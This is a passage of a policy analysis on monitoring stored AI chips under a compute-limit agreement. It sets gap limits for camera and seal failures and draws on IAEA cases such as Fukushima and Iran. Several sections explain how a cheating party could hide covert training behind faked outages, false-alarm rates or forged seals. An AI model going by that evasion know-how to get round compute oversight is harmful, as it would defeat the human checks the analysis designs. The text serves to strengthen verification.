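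The penalty for being caught also depends on whether anyone else believes the accusation. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a later paper in cryptography, extends the model to give whoever detects cheating a certificate that can convince outsiders and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. It argues that the fear of public exposure or legal consequences is so strong that even a small chance of detection would then deter cheating. In a chip store, a signed reading from a power meter might serve this purpose, but a dead camera would not, because it shows only that the camera failed.

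### The cover that tolerated failures provide

This is the weak point in applying the argument to gaps. Cankaya concedes that deterrence suffers if a cheat knows that others will accept malfunction as an explanation. A reader commenting on the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* goes further, arguing that a cheat could succeed without avoiding the checks, by staying within the normal range of false alarms until inspectors learn to ignore them. The rate of false alarms would then limit what any investigation could prove.

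The comment is about software that flags suspicious computing, but it applies to cameras too. If a storage site loses monitoring four times a year for innocent reasons, a fifth loss will not attract much attention.

An average detection rate can also be misleading. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a participant who cheats 1 per cent of the time and is otherwise honest. Even perfect checks would catch this participant in at most 1 per cent of cases, so Aumann and Lindell measure detection against the number of attempts to cheat. Likewise, inspectors who have reviewed a hundred gaps and found nothing may know very little about their chance of detecting cheating when it happens.

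The calculated limit and the allowance answer much of the objection because they don't depend on anyone's motives. A party that fakes every failure cannot hide more than 30 per cent of a run in a year without a custody break, and the parties have already agreed to risk that much computing. The cheat's best remaining option is to use up the allowance every year, which should produce a noticeable series of gaps just under the limit.

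Neither the limit nor the allowance helps if the response comes too late. Cankaya makes the same point about audits in a footnote to the online version of the draft, saying that deterrence works only if others enforce the consequences in time.

### Zero tolerance

The strictest rule would treat every monitoring gap as a custody break. It is simple, needs no estimate of handling time, and prevents a cheater from using ordinary failures as cover. It also fits the MIRI draft's requirement that inspectors continually verify that hardware stays off. For the large installed hall, the calculated limit of 45 minutes is already close to zero.

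Similarly, Aumann and Lindell's basic definition allows a participant who stops partway through to count as a cheat. They acknowledge that honest computers crash, but argue that an honest participant can save its progress to disk and resume, so an unrecoverable crash at a critical moment would be highly suspicious. Likewise, an owner who can cheaply fit batteries and a second recorder has less excuse for losing all monitoring than one who can't. Aumann and Lindell also define a more lenient version, in which honest stopping never counts as cheating. They call it highly desirable but warn that it may require too many resources.

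The main argument against zero tolerance is that it would cause too many false alarms. If, hypothetically, 200 stores each lost all monitoring twice a year, the agreement would produce more than one custody break a day. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if one side treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. He cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of acting on ambiguous evidence.

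Supporters can reply that a custody break is not an accusation. That is a good answer for crated chips if counting them is enough to close the case. It is a poor one for installed racks, because nobody can prove afterwards that a hall stayed off during a five-minute monitoring failure. Unresolved breaks would pile up until governments either ignored them or used them as a pretext.

*Imperfect inspection games over time* models this trade-off for an inspector who may raise a false alarm or miss a real violation, and whose loss grows steadily from the violation until its detection. The model fits chips only partly, because a covert run causes the other side no loss until the handling is over, so a short gap can be harmless. After that, the larger the store, the faster the loss grows.

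### One limit for every site

A single figure, such as 24 hours, would be easier than a formula to negotiate and to explain to a minister. Nobody could bargain for an exception, and both sides could see that they were being treated equally. Scher and colleagues warn that using different verification methods at different sites could damage the agreement if governments thought the differences were unfair. The IAEA's timeliness goals are also fixed figures, although there is one for each category of material.

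No single gap limit suits all three stores. A 24-hour gap at the installed hall could hide 23 hours of computing, enough for eight forbidden runs. The same gap at the crated store could hide at most ten hours on 1,000 chips, or less than 4 per cent of one run. A limit that was safe at all three would have to be about 45 minutes. The owner of a few dozen crates would then face nearly the same rules as under zero tolerance, with no gain in security.

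### A limit calculated for each site

Nuclear inspectors already vary their monitoring using the same reasoning as for handling time. The IAEA sets its cameras to take pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, depending on what the cameras need to detect, with longer intervals in storage areas than in enrichment plants. Gabor Hadfi, who heads the agency's surveillance team, explains that if somebody needs to install a crane to move the material, less frequent pictures will still reveal it.

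The MIRI draft also allows this, since it directs the Technical Body to use different approaches for different clusters. However, it bases the differences on how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security, and it suggests that sensitive sites might give foreign inspectors less physical access. Such a site might need a longer gap limit because visits would take longer to arrange, but its chips could be misused just as quickly. The parties should resist any request to lengthen a limit because a site is sensitive.

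Calculated limits have two disadvantages. Owners will argue that their store is unusually hard to empty, and inspectors will struggle to disprove it. If the limit is published, a cheat also knows exactly how long a faked failure can last before custody is broken.

The Technical Body could solve most of the first problem by setting one handling time for each kind of storage and applying it to every owner. Only the type and number of chips would then vary, and the register already records both. The second problem matters less than it seems, because the formula already assumes that a cheating owner will use the whole gap, and counts and short-notice visits would still catch some who tried it. If evidence shows that an owner deliberately disabled the devices, that should be a violation however long the gap was.

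On balance, a calculated limit with standard inputs is the best of the three rules. It is more complicated, but the parties could simplify it considerably by grouping stores into perhaps a dozen classes and giving each class a round number of hours. For the largest installed halls, the limit would be so short that it would amount to zero tolerance in practice. An owner who could not accept a 45-minute limit could disconnect the racks and have 12 hours instead.

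## Arranging the store so that ordinary failures stay within the limit

An owner who never cheats can still break custody if a failed camera takes longer to replace than the gap limit allows. The limits calculated so far run from 45 minutes for a large hall of installed racks to a month for a small store of crates. Whether ordinary failures stay within these limits depends on how soon inspectors can get trustworthy evidence again and how long the building would delay an owner who tried to cheat. The IAEA has decades of experience with both, much of it from stores of spent reactor fuel.

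### What each device leaves behind when it fails

A camera that stops records nothing until somebody restarts it, and a running camera can be useless if the lights go out or something blocks its view. *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), an IAEA handbook of the agency's instruments, warns that a recording made without light is inconclusive. A power cut usually puts the lights out, so the agency has a battery-powered lamp for its cameras. *International Safeguards in the Design of Facilities for Long Term Spent Fuel*, a 2018 IAEA guide for designers of fuel stores, also advises keeping cranes and scaffolding out of the cameras' view.

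Cameras also miss whatever happens between pictures. The IAEA takes stills instead of film because they use less battery power and are easier to review, according to *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016). The interval between pictures has to be much shorter than the fastest possible removal, and short enough that a moving item appears in at least two pictures, so that the reviewer can see which way it went.

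Ten minutes between pictures can be enough for spent fuel but would be far too long for crated AI servers. Thieves could remove two servers from a building in 15 minutes, and each crate might cross the camera's view in one minute. To photograph a crate twice, the camera would need to take a picture at least every 30 seconds. At that rate, an IAEA camera from 2011 could store about 52 days of pictures on one memory card. A door sensor can also trigger extra pictures when somebody enters.

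A passive seal needs no electricity, so its evidence survives even a week-long power cut. The IAEA's most common type is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. An inspector removes it and takes it to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the markings inside the cap with earlier images. Another type, called COBRA, uses a fibre-optic cable. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and an inspector can photograph the resulting pattern of light on the spot. With either type, nobody learns that the seal was opened until someone visits. If the gap limit is measured in hours, the metal cap is a poor choice because it has to travel to Vienna before anyone can confirm it is genuine.

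A seal also gives little assurance if someone can get into the container another way. The IAEA inspects both the seal and the whole container for damage, and it prefers doors without external hinges. An ordinary server rack has side panels that anyone can unscrew, so an intact seal on its front door is weak evidence that no one has reached the chips. Racks would need to stand in a locked steel cage.

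An electronic seal sends a pulse of light through a fibre loop about eight times a second and records when the loop is opened and for how long. Its main batteries last two years, and it can report over a data link or trigger a camera. Door sensors and power meters can also report immediately, but only while they have electricity and a working link.

| Device | What stops it | Evidence left afterwards | When inspectors find out |
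|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | No power or light, blocked view, faulty electronics | Pictures up to the failure | At the next status report |
| Passive seal | Damage or a successful forgery | Whether anyone has opened it | At the next visit |
| Electronic seal | Flat battery, faulty electronics | A dated log of openings up to the failure | At once, if the link works |
| Door sensor or power meter | No power, faulty electronics | Stored readings up to the failure | At once, if the link works |

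A broken data link is less serious than any of these failures, provided the devices keep their own records. IAEA cameras store pictures inside the housing for this reason. As long as those pictures survive, there is no gap in the evidence. But a cheat might destroy the camera before inspectors see them, so inspectors should send somebody as if a gap had begun and decide afterwards whether one had.

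### Getting through a power cut

A power cut need not cause a gap. The IAEA's system for groups of up to six cameras has a backup supply that lasts about 48 hours, and one of its portable cameras can run on batteries for up to 100 days. If the lamps also have backup batteries, the chips stay in view as long as a device reports that it has switched to batteries and someone can bring a generator or fresh batteries before they run out.

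Staff can repair a fault within the limit only if they notice it in time. IAEA computers collect data on the condition of remote equipment every night, and technicians can often fix faults without travelling. At the end of 2019, the agency was receiving data remotely from 140 facilities in 30 states, including 775 streams from cameras and 559 from electronic seals, according to the IAEA (2020). A nightly check is frequent enough for inspectors who have a month or more to detect a diversion, but it is too slow for a 12-hour limit, because a fault just after one check would go unnoticed for almost a day.

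A chip store would need to send a signal every minute or so. The data would cost little, but every brief interruption would raise an alarm, so the site would also need a second link, perhaps by satellite. The owner's staff sometimes cut the power by accident, so the IAEA recommends putting monitoring equipment on separate, clearly labelled circuits.

### How often the equipment fails

Published failure rates are scarce and old. *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, reports one failure in 170 unit-months of field tests on the digital cameras that the IAEA introduced in the late 1990s. That is one failure per camera every 14 years, but an estimate based on a single failure is very uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly have been as high as one every two and a half years. A store with ten such cameras would have an outage every 3 to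 17 months on average.

The IAEA's cameras, unattended monitors and electronic seals had all exceeded its target of 99 per cent availability by 2019. It credits this to spare capacity in the design and to preventive maintenance. But it calculates availability from the number of failures per use, so the figure is a poor guide to hours out of service. *Containment and Surveillance* (Richter, 2008) gives three months of unattended operation as an example of how long a device should work without failing. If that counted as one use, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean a failure about every 25 years. By contrast, a device out of service 1 per cent of the time would leave a store unwatched for 88 hours a year.

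There seems to be no published figure for the IAEA's repair times. Hooper and Kerr (1984), in *An Analysis of IAEA Surveillance Camera Reliability*, discussed repair time as part of the reliability of a whole camera system. They also found that the number of pictures a camera had taken described its performance better than its time in service did. Digital cameras have fewer moving parts, so taking pictures often probably wears them out less.

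In 2019, IAEA staff spent 1,133 working days, excluding travel, installing, maintaining and supporting equipment in the field. The agency had more than 1,400 cameras, as well as seals and sensors, so this was less than a day per camera. Most cameras evidently run unattended for long periods. The parties to a chip agreement should record every repair time from the start, because their limits will depend on those times.

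### Two devices that cannot fail together

Two independent devices will rarely be out of service at once. If each camera fails once every 14 years and a repair takes three days, both will be out together about once in 12,000 years. At the higher failure rate, this would happen about once in 400 years. Nearly all gaps in monitoring will therefore have a shared cause, such as a long power cut, a fire, a software fault or sabotage.

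The IAEA's digital cameras shared a weakness that the field tests missed. After the agency approved them in July 1998, some began to change the dates on their pictures and lose their settings. The designer suspected a circuit and released new software in December 1999, but upgraded cameras failed in the same way a few months later. In August 2000, a German laboratory reproduced the fault by bombarding a camera with neutrons. The IAEA's specifications had not mentioned radiation, and the agency had installed some cameras where neutron levels were high. The American programme that supports the agency spent over $500,000 finding and fixing the problem, and also paid for independent tests.

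Neutrons are unlikely to damage cameras in a chip store, but heat, electrical noise or a bad software update could disable every camera of the same model. A second identical camera would not protect against these failures.

When the IAEA pairs devices on material that is hard to reach or measure, it normally chooses two that work on different physical principles, so that no single fault or method of tampering defeats both. Spent fuel is the standard example, because inspectors can't easily check the contents of a closed cask. A 2013 report by Argonne National Laboratory lists re-verification among the main difficulties of storing such fuel for decades. The IAEA prefers to measure the fuel before storage and then watch the casks with a pair of devices, such as a seal and a camera. In 2019, it developed or improved such arrangements for a dry fuel store in Pakistan and for waste facilities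 in Canada. Pairs cost more, but recovery is easier when only one device fails.

Crated chips are easy to recount, so one camera system and a good seal may be enough for them. Installed racks, like nuclear fuel in a cask, are hard to recheck, so the parties should spend their money on paired monitoring systems there.

In a hall where the chips are installed, a power meter would work well with a passive seal that holds the main circuit breakers open. The 610 racks in the earlier example draw 82 MW, so a small hidden cable could not power them all. If a power cut stops the meter, it stops the racks too, unless they have another supply. If the meter breaks, an intact seal shows afterwards that the breakers stayed open. The 45-minute limit would then apply only when both had failed.

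The weak point is that someone could connect a second power supply. Racks equivalent to 10,000 H100s need about 8 MW, which portable generators can provide, so inspectors would have to make sure that no generators or spare cables could reach the hall. The monitoring equipment would also need its own circuit.

### From failure to restored cover

Suppose all the devices at a store fail together and no seal survives. The gap lasts until somebody notices the failure, confirms it, reaches the site and restores some form of cover. The figures below are illustrative, and only the 12 hours of travel come from the MIRI draft.

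| Step | Nightly report, inspectors abroad | Constant report, inspectors in the country | Constant report, inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 24 h | 15 min | 1 min |
| Confirm it remotely | 4 h | 1 h | 4 min |
| Decide and fly | 16 h | – | – |
| Travel to the site | 12 h | 12 h | 10 min |
| Restore cover | 4 h | 2 h | at once |
| **Total** | **60 h** | **about 15 h** | **15 min** |

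An inspector on site restores coverage by watching the chips, since the IAEA counts human observation as surveillance. In a hall where the equipment is supposed to be off, the inspector would also notice immediately if the pumps and fans were running.

With a nightly report and inspectors abroad, a complete failure would break custody at all three stores if the parties guarded against a run of 10^24 FLOP. The limits for that run are 35 hours for 1,000 H100-equivalents in crates, 12 hours for 10,000 in unplugged racks and 45 minutes for 100,000 in an installed hall. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limits are a month, 12 days and 28 hours, so the same arrangement would be fast enough for the crates and unplugged racks but not for the hall. With constant reports and inspectors who caught the next flight, the total delay would be about 31 hours, still slightly too long for the hall.

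Inspectors in the country could reach the crated store with 20 hours left before the limit, but they would reach the unplugged racks about three hours after it, because the journey alone uses up the time allowed. The parties could station inspectors closer or let the owner's staff make some of the repairs. The IAEA's newest cameras keep the sensitive parts in a sealed core, so other people can replace the other modules without risking the authenticity of the data. With spare modules at the store, a technician might restore a camera within three hours of the failure. An inspector would still have to come if the core itself had failed, and in any case to count the chips afterwards.

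When unattended equipment measures or monitors fuel, the IAEA may ask for up to three working days to check the data for gaps and undeclared activity. If a camera failed on a Friday evening, the IAEA might not finish the check until Wednesday. At chip stores, software should look for missing or dark pictures as the data arrives, which the IAEA already does in part, and somebody has to be on duty, including at night, to act on the result.

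For an installed hall with a 45-minute limit, only resident inspectors can respond fast enough. The IAEA calls round-the-clock human surveillance prohibitively expensive. Always having one person on duty takes about five staff, and having a pair from opposing sides takes ten. That expense would be out of proportion for a few dozen crates but small for a hall whose chips are worth billions of dollars. The owner may object more to having foreign inspectors on site than to the cost.

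Fewer, larger stores would spread the cost of resident staff. Argonne National Laboratory notes that one central store for spent fuel allows better surveillance and saves inspectors' travel, though its larger stock could make it more attractive for diversion. Gathering unplugged racks of chips in one place makes sense, because their limit hardly depends on the size of the store. The parties should avoid gathering installed racks behind a single set of devices.

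### Buildings that slow a cheat down

If inspectors can't arrive sooner, the owner can make the chips slower to misuse. Under the formula for the gap limit, an extra hour of handling lengthens the limit by half an hour, or by a full hour once timed trials have confirmed the delay. The table gives illustrative calculations of what some changes might achieve against a run of 10^24 FLOP, with the same safety margin as before.

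| Change | Limit before | Limit after |
|---|---|---|
| Split a hall of 610 racks into ten rooms that cannot fail together | 45 min | about 3 h |
| Remove the hall's network cables | 45 min | about 4 h |
| Disable power and cooling around 61 unplugged racks | about 4 h | 12 h |
| Block in the 61 racks with concrete | 12 h | 18 h |
| Halve the rate at which racks can leave, using one narrow exit | 12 h | nearly 15 h |

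If the store were divided into ten separate rooms, a failure in one would expose the equivalent of 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000. The IAEA suggests sealed partitions in fuel stores for a related reason, which is that inspectors have less to re-verify if they lose track of part of the stock. Each room needs its own power supply, cameras and meter, so the equipment could cost nearly ten times as much. If all the rooms lose monitoring at the same time, the limit for the whole hall applies.

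Storing the network cables at another site adds at most the labour of reconnecting them, because a state that planned ahead could buy a second set. The hall has about 44,000 fast connections, so at a minute each, 100 people would need about seven hours. The measure also does little to prevent smaller jobs. A single rack can still work on its own and would reach the draft's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in about a week, and all the racks could run copies of an existing model without the network. Repeated unplugging also risks damaging the connectors, and somebody has to monitor the second site.

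The 12-hour limit for unplugged racks holds only if the store has no usable power or cooling, because it assumes that a cheat has to take the racks elsewhere to run them. If the owner only unplugs the racks and leaves them beside live sockets and full coolant pipes, a large crew might reconnect them within an hour, and the limit would fall to about four hours. The owner would have to disable the building's supply as well, for instance by removing a section of the main power conductors and draining the cooling system. A plain warehouse with neither power nor cooling is better still. The drawback is a slow return to service, which matters to an owner who hopes to switch the chips on again when verification improves.

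*Heavy barriers.* Suppose a crew with a crane needs six hours to move the concrete blocks in front of the racks and six to put them back. This adds 12 hours to the handling time and six to the limit, so inspectors based in the country would arrive in time. The blocks would also slow theft. Removing two crated servers from behind them would take over six hours instead of 15 minutes, so inspectors would no longer need to count the chips after every short gap. The IAEA has a similar category for fuel stores, "difficult to access", which requires that the contents are hard to reach and that any attempt to reach them is easy to detect.

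Barriers also slow down the inspectors, who would need the same crane for every count, so barriers work best where counts are rare. Inspectors would have to check that there is no other way in, and the IAEA prefers to inspect an underground or concrete store before the builders pour the concrete, to check for tunnels beneath it. Inspectors can't do this in an existing warehouse, where scanning the floor would be a weaker substitute.

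*Few exits.* With one narrow loading door, a crew might remove 10 racks an hour instead of 20. A cheat would then do best to take about 40 racks instead of nearly all of them. Fewer doors also need fewer cameras. But fire rules require emergency exits, which would need alarms and seals. Exits also have to be small enough to stop the stored items. Bends in a ventilation duct will stop a fuel assembly several metres long, but a tray of four AI chips fits through any door.

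The owner should plan these features before construction. The IAEA has found that adding cables and wall openings during or after construction can cost much more than including them in the design.

### Design checklist

- Calculate the gap limit first, and then add up the time needed to notice a failure, confirm it, travel and restore cover. If the total is longer than the limit, move the inspectors closer or slow the building down.
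- If the limit is under an hour, station inspectors at the site and seal the circuit breakers open.
- If it is between about 15 hours and two and a half days, keep inspectors in the country and have the devices report every minute.
- If it is several days or more, nightly reports and inspectors based abroad are enough.
- For a limit of 12 hours, shorten the journey, let the owner's staff replace camera modules, or add barriers.
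- Fit cameras, lamps and data links with batteries that last longer than the inspectors' whole response time.
- Set the camera interval to no more than half the time that the quickest thief would be in view.
- Where a count cannot settle what happened, use two devices that share no power supply, software or principle of operation. At least one should be a seal that inspectors can check on the spot.
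- Divide installed racks into separate rooms until the limit for one room is longer than the response time.

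## Judging a gap that has happened

When monitoring lapses despite batteries and spare parts, somebody has to decide whether inspectors can still presume that the chips stayed in place and unused. The owner will want the lapse to look short, a suspicious rival will want it to look long, and the cause of the failure is often still unknown. The parties can avoid much of the argument by agreeing on a procedure beforehand. The four steps below deal only with how long the chips were unmonitored and what could have happened to them meanwhile.

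### Four steps

Inspectors should first date the gap, which runs from the last record they trust to the next one, regardless of when somebody noticed the alarm. If they later recover pictures from inside a dead camera, the start moves forward to the last of those. If the pictures are lost, it moves back to the last ones they received, or to their last visit. Inspectors should judge the gap while it is still open, using the present time as its end and recalculating as it grows.

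Next, inspectors list the devices and other layers of evidence that kept working. A layer counts only if it worked for the whole period and inspectors can check its record for tampering. They must also determine which kinds of cheating each layer would have revealed. If the layers together cover every chip and every way of misusing it, there was no gap. If they cover only part of the store, the calculation needs to include only the rest of it.

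The owner's records are the weakest layer, and a disaster can destroy them along with the cameras. In a workshop run by Bandarra, Böschen and colleagues (*Nuclear safeguards during crises*, 2024), 18 researchers advised the IAEA on an imaginary store of 75 sealed casks that inspectors could not reach. In one scenario, a flood cut communications and threatened the store's records. Inspectors of a chip store should therefore keep their own copies of the register and of the photographs of each seal.

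The third step is to calculate the most computing that the gap could have hidden:

hidden chip-hours = uncovered H100-equivalents × (length of the gap − credited handling time)

The credited handling time is half the fastest estimate, as in the limits with a safety margin. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling, takes about 281,000 chip-hours. Inspectors then add the chip-hours from the party's other gaps in the past twelve months. They also compare the gap with the removal time to see whether a thief could have stolen a significant number of chips.

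The last step is to assign one of three results.

| Result | When it applies | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Outage with no gap | Other layers covered every chip and every way of misusing it throughout | Check those layers' records and repair the failed device |
| Gap within the limit | The gap is shorter than the store's limit, and the year's total is within the allowance | Count and authenticate the chips and check the seals, which closes the case if nothing is wrong |
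| Custody break | The gap is longer than the limit, the total is over the allowance, or the count finds chips missing or fake | Count what is there to set a new starting point, and record the possible hidden computing as unresolved |

A gap shorter than the removal time needs only an entry in the log, unless it takes the party over its allowance.

### Confidence that declines with time

The procedure sorts gaps into three classes, although the evidence behind them varies continuously. Bean, Blair and Pickett (2014), three researchers at American national laboratories, proposed expressing confidence as a percentage in *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions with Confidence*. The percentage depends on how good the first measurement was, the time since then, how often somebody checks, how often the equipment fails and what an adversary might do. For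 a single method, such as a seal, they multiply these factors, so a zero for any of them makes the result zero.

Confidence is highest just after inspectors verify the material. It declines until the next check restores it, and drops suddenly when a device fails. Below some threshold, inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement and have to verify the material again. Bean and colleagues do not quantify the factors or the threshold, and they call for a rigorous analysis of how much each device contributes.

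For crated chips, we can calculate how the length of a gap affects confidence. Confidence that nobody has used the chips need not fall until the handling time has passed, but confidence that nobody has stolen two crates starts to fall after about 15 minutes.

Bean and colleagues combine several methods by taking a weighted average, which produces an odd result when one method fails. Suppose a seal gives 90 per cent confidence, a failed camera gives none, and the two have equal weight. The average is 45 per cent, yet a store with the same seal and no camera would score 90. A better measure is the probability that at least one device would have revealed tampering, which is still 90 per cent after the camera fails. That calculation assumes that the devices fail independently, and Bean and colleagues warn that their average also leaves out shared causes of failure.

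Bean and colleagues also disagree with the IAEA about pairs of devices. The agency accepts a pair's result only if both devices worked and neither shows tampering. They point out that a single failure then removes all confidence, and they would prefer that it only reduce confidence. Their argument is better for crated chips, because inspectors can count the chips to back up the device that still works. The IAEA's stricter rule is more attractive for installed racks, where inspectors can't learn anything about use by counting chips. For racks, the parties could accept one working device for a short time and set a deadline for repairing the other.

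How knowledge gets lost depends on what is happening to the material, and Bean and colleagues describe three scenarios:

- *Storage.* Inspectors measure the material when it arrives and confirm where the operator puts it. After that, they periodically check identification numbers, seals and camera pictures, possibly for decades. A chip store mostly belongs here.
- *Bulk processing.* The work itself erodes knowledge, even if every device functions. When an operator divides one container among three, some material stays behind in the first container, the equipment and the filters, so inspectors have to monitor the process as well as the items. A workshop that strips dead servers for parts would raise a similar problem.
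- *Transport.* Knowledge depends on an electronic seal that records any opening of the container, and an inspector has to be there at least when somebody removes it. Many shippers refuse live monitoring as too intrusive. If the seal on a lorry of servers fails, the gap therefore runs from the last reading before departure to the count on arrival.

Bean and colleagues also suggest checking at least twice in the time the fastest diversion would take. If diverting fresh reactor fuel would take twelve months, inspectors should check it every six months. They leave open how to judge a seal that appears broken when a camera in the same area shows no undeclared activity. Under the four steps, the seal had an outage but there was no gap, provided the camera would have shown anyone opening the container.

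### Fukushima after March 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the IAEA could no longer monitor the whole site. *Responding to Evolving Safeguards Challenges at Fukushima Dai-ichi* (Murray, Persin and colleagues, 2021) describes what followed. Six reactors and two fuel stores held 14,633 fuel assemblies. The surveillance cameras lost power, and inspectors could not reach the seals on the reactor cores. For each facility, the agency opened an *anomaly*, its term for an unusual condition that restricts its ability to conclude that nobody has diverted material.

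Inspectors first returned in October 2011, after about seven months, more than twice the three-month timeliness goal for spent fuel. They replaced the cameras in the least damaged facilities and the seals they could reach, but they couldn't verify the fuel in the ponds, so they left it under surveillance until the cranes worked again. Within four years, they had verified all the fuel in those facilities, about 70 per cent of the site's assemblies, and closed the anomalies there. They verified the fuel from reactor 4 by the end of 2014 and the fuel from reactor 3's pond by early 2021. In August 2021, the ponds of reactors 1 and 2 and three damaged cores were still unverified.

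In these cases, new cameras stopped the gap from growing, but the anomalies stayed open until inspectors had verified the fuel itself. Deposits hid the serial numbers on some fresh fuel, so inspectors used a new detector to confirm that it contained uranium-235.

The agency looked for evidence that the fuel nobody could reach had not left the site. It put cameras and radiation detectors on a hillside facing the reactors, made short-notice visits and studied satellite images. Inspectors also measured radiation around the site, which confirmed why some areas were closed. The owner of a flooded or burnt-out chip store might likewise claim that nobody could have got in, and inspectors should accept this only if they can check it.

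Checks after a monitoring gap work well for spent fuel. A state has to destroy an assembly to extract its plutonium, so an intact assembly in the pond is good evidence that nobody has used it. A chip looks the same after a training run, so a seven-month gap at a chip store would leave permanent doubt about whether anyone had used the chips.

### The cameras at Karaj

A workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, is a closer parallel because the cameras there watched an activity. The workshop made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran stopped inspectors' access in February 2021 but let the cameras keep recording, and said it would hand over the data if the 2015 nuclear agreement came back into force. In June an apparent attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the workshop. According to Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021), Iran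 showed inspectors the four cameras on 4 September. One was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two seemed intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, wrote that the agency could not recover continuity of knowledge over what the cameras had recorded.

In December, Iran agreed to let the agency install new cameras. Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished* reports that the recordings would stay under seal in Iran, where inspectors could not view them. In June 2022, Iran removed all the monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 agreement.

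The last trustworthy evidence dates from February 2021, because inspectors had not seen the recordings made since then. The gap therefore began before the attack in June 2021 and the removal a year later. The IAEA's status table also lists February 2021 as the date of its last verification of centrifuge manufacturing. The gap was still open in November 2026, after nearly six years.

Crisis Group quotes Grossi telling the IAEA's Board of Governors that the agency's confidence "had been declining over time" and had recently fallen significantly further. Bean and colleagues describe the same pattern of a slow decline followed by a sudden drop.

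According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges when the monitoring equipment was removed, and it will not be able to restore it. Inspectors could count every centrifuge they found and still not know how many Iran had made.

### Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025

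Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The IAEA stopped its inspections that day and had decided to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of the month. They had last visited the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June, the main plant at Natanz on 27 May and the conversion plant at Isfahan on 21 May. Unless later recordings survive, the gap at each site starts on the date of its last visit, up to 23 days before the first attack. The difference hardly matters after seventeen months, but it would have been important in the first few weeks.

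The agency estimated that on 13 June Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. It had verified all but 8 kg of the 60 per cent material. The 440.9 kg contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. No inspector has seen this material since the attacks, so Iran could have diverted all of it.

Satellite images were the main form of monitoring left. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the agency told Iran on 6 February 2026 that images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not agree. The images could not show what the vehicles carried.

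The IAEA described the gap in its monitoring of Iran's nuclear material in more serious terms as the gap grew. On 30 July 2025, it reminded Iran that the timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that verification was overdue, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). That September, it reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's stocks of nuclear material. By June 2026, it was calling verification "long overdue". In a November 2026 report quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Grossi wrote that the agency could not conclude that there had been no diversion, but he did not write that Iran had diverted anything. Inspectors who declare a custody break should likewise distinguish between being unable to rule out diversion and finding that it occurred.

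By November 2025, the IAEA had resumed inspections at many of Iran's undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026, and in early June inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station. On 18 November, Grossi said continuity had been lost for about 18 months and asked Iran for gradual steps back towards normal inspections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

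Inspectors never had continuous knowledge of one Iranian enrichment plant. Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The four steps would not work there because inspectors have no earlier record from which to date a gap. They would also not work for a chip store that inspectors had never counted, however good its cameras were.

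### Nine days without cameras at a crated store

The nuclear cases lasted months or years. A shorter failure can be harder to judge because a few hours may change the result. The following case is invented and its figures are illustrative. It uses the earlier store of 55 crated servers, equivalent to 1,000 H100s, with a gap limit of 35 hours against a run of 10^24 FLOP.

The cameras take their last clear picture at 18:00 on Friday 1 May. The limit expires at 05:00 on Sunday 3 May, 27 hours before anybody notices the failure at 08:00 on Monday. Replacement cameras start working at 18:00 on Sunday 10 May, 216 hours after the last clear picture.

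*With intact seals.* Each crate has a fibre-optic seal that inspectors can check on the spot. On 11 May, the inspector counts 55 crates, finds that every seal matches and sees no damage to the crate walls. A server can't run inside a closed crate, so even if somebody drove a crate away and brought it back, its chips did no computing. The nine days therefore count as an outage with no gap. Until the inspector has read the seals, the parties should treat the case as a custody break.

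A skilled cheat might have forged the seals. Suppose an inspector has a 10 per cent chance of spotting each forgery, independently of the others. A cheat who forged the seals for all 55 servers would be caught 99.7 per cent of the time, but one who forged them for only two would be caught 19 per cent of the time. With so few crates, the inspector might as well open all of them and check the servers. That would reveal any theft, but not the use of a few servers that were returned and resealed with good forgeries.

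Now suppose damp has made the seals on five crates unreadable. The crates hold the equivalent of about 91 H100s, which could have done at most 19,700 chip-hours in 216 hours, even if handling took no time. That is 7 per cent of a forbidden run, below the limit of a tenth for a single gap. Inspectors can close the case by authenticating the five servers, and they add the 19,700 chip-hours to the party's total for the year.

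Without seals, the crates went unmonitored for all 216 hours. After subtracting the seven hours credited for handling, inspectors have to assume that 1,000 H100-equivalents may have computed for 209 hours. That is 209,000 chip-hours, 74 per cent of a forbidden run and more than seven times the draft's ceiling for post-training. The gap is six times the limit, so custody is broken.

Bean and colleagues' checking rule gives the same answer. A cheat would need about 295 hours to remove the servers, complete a whole run and return them, so inspectors should check at least every six days. In this case, nobody checked for nine days.

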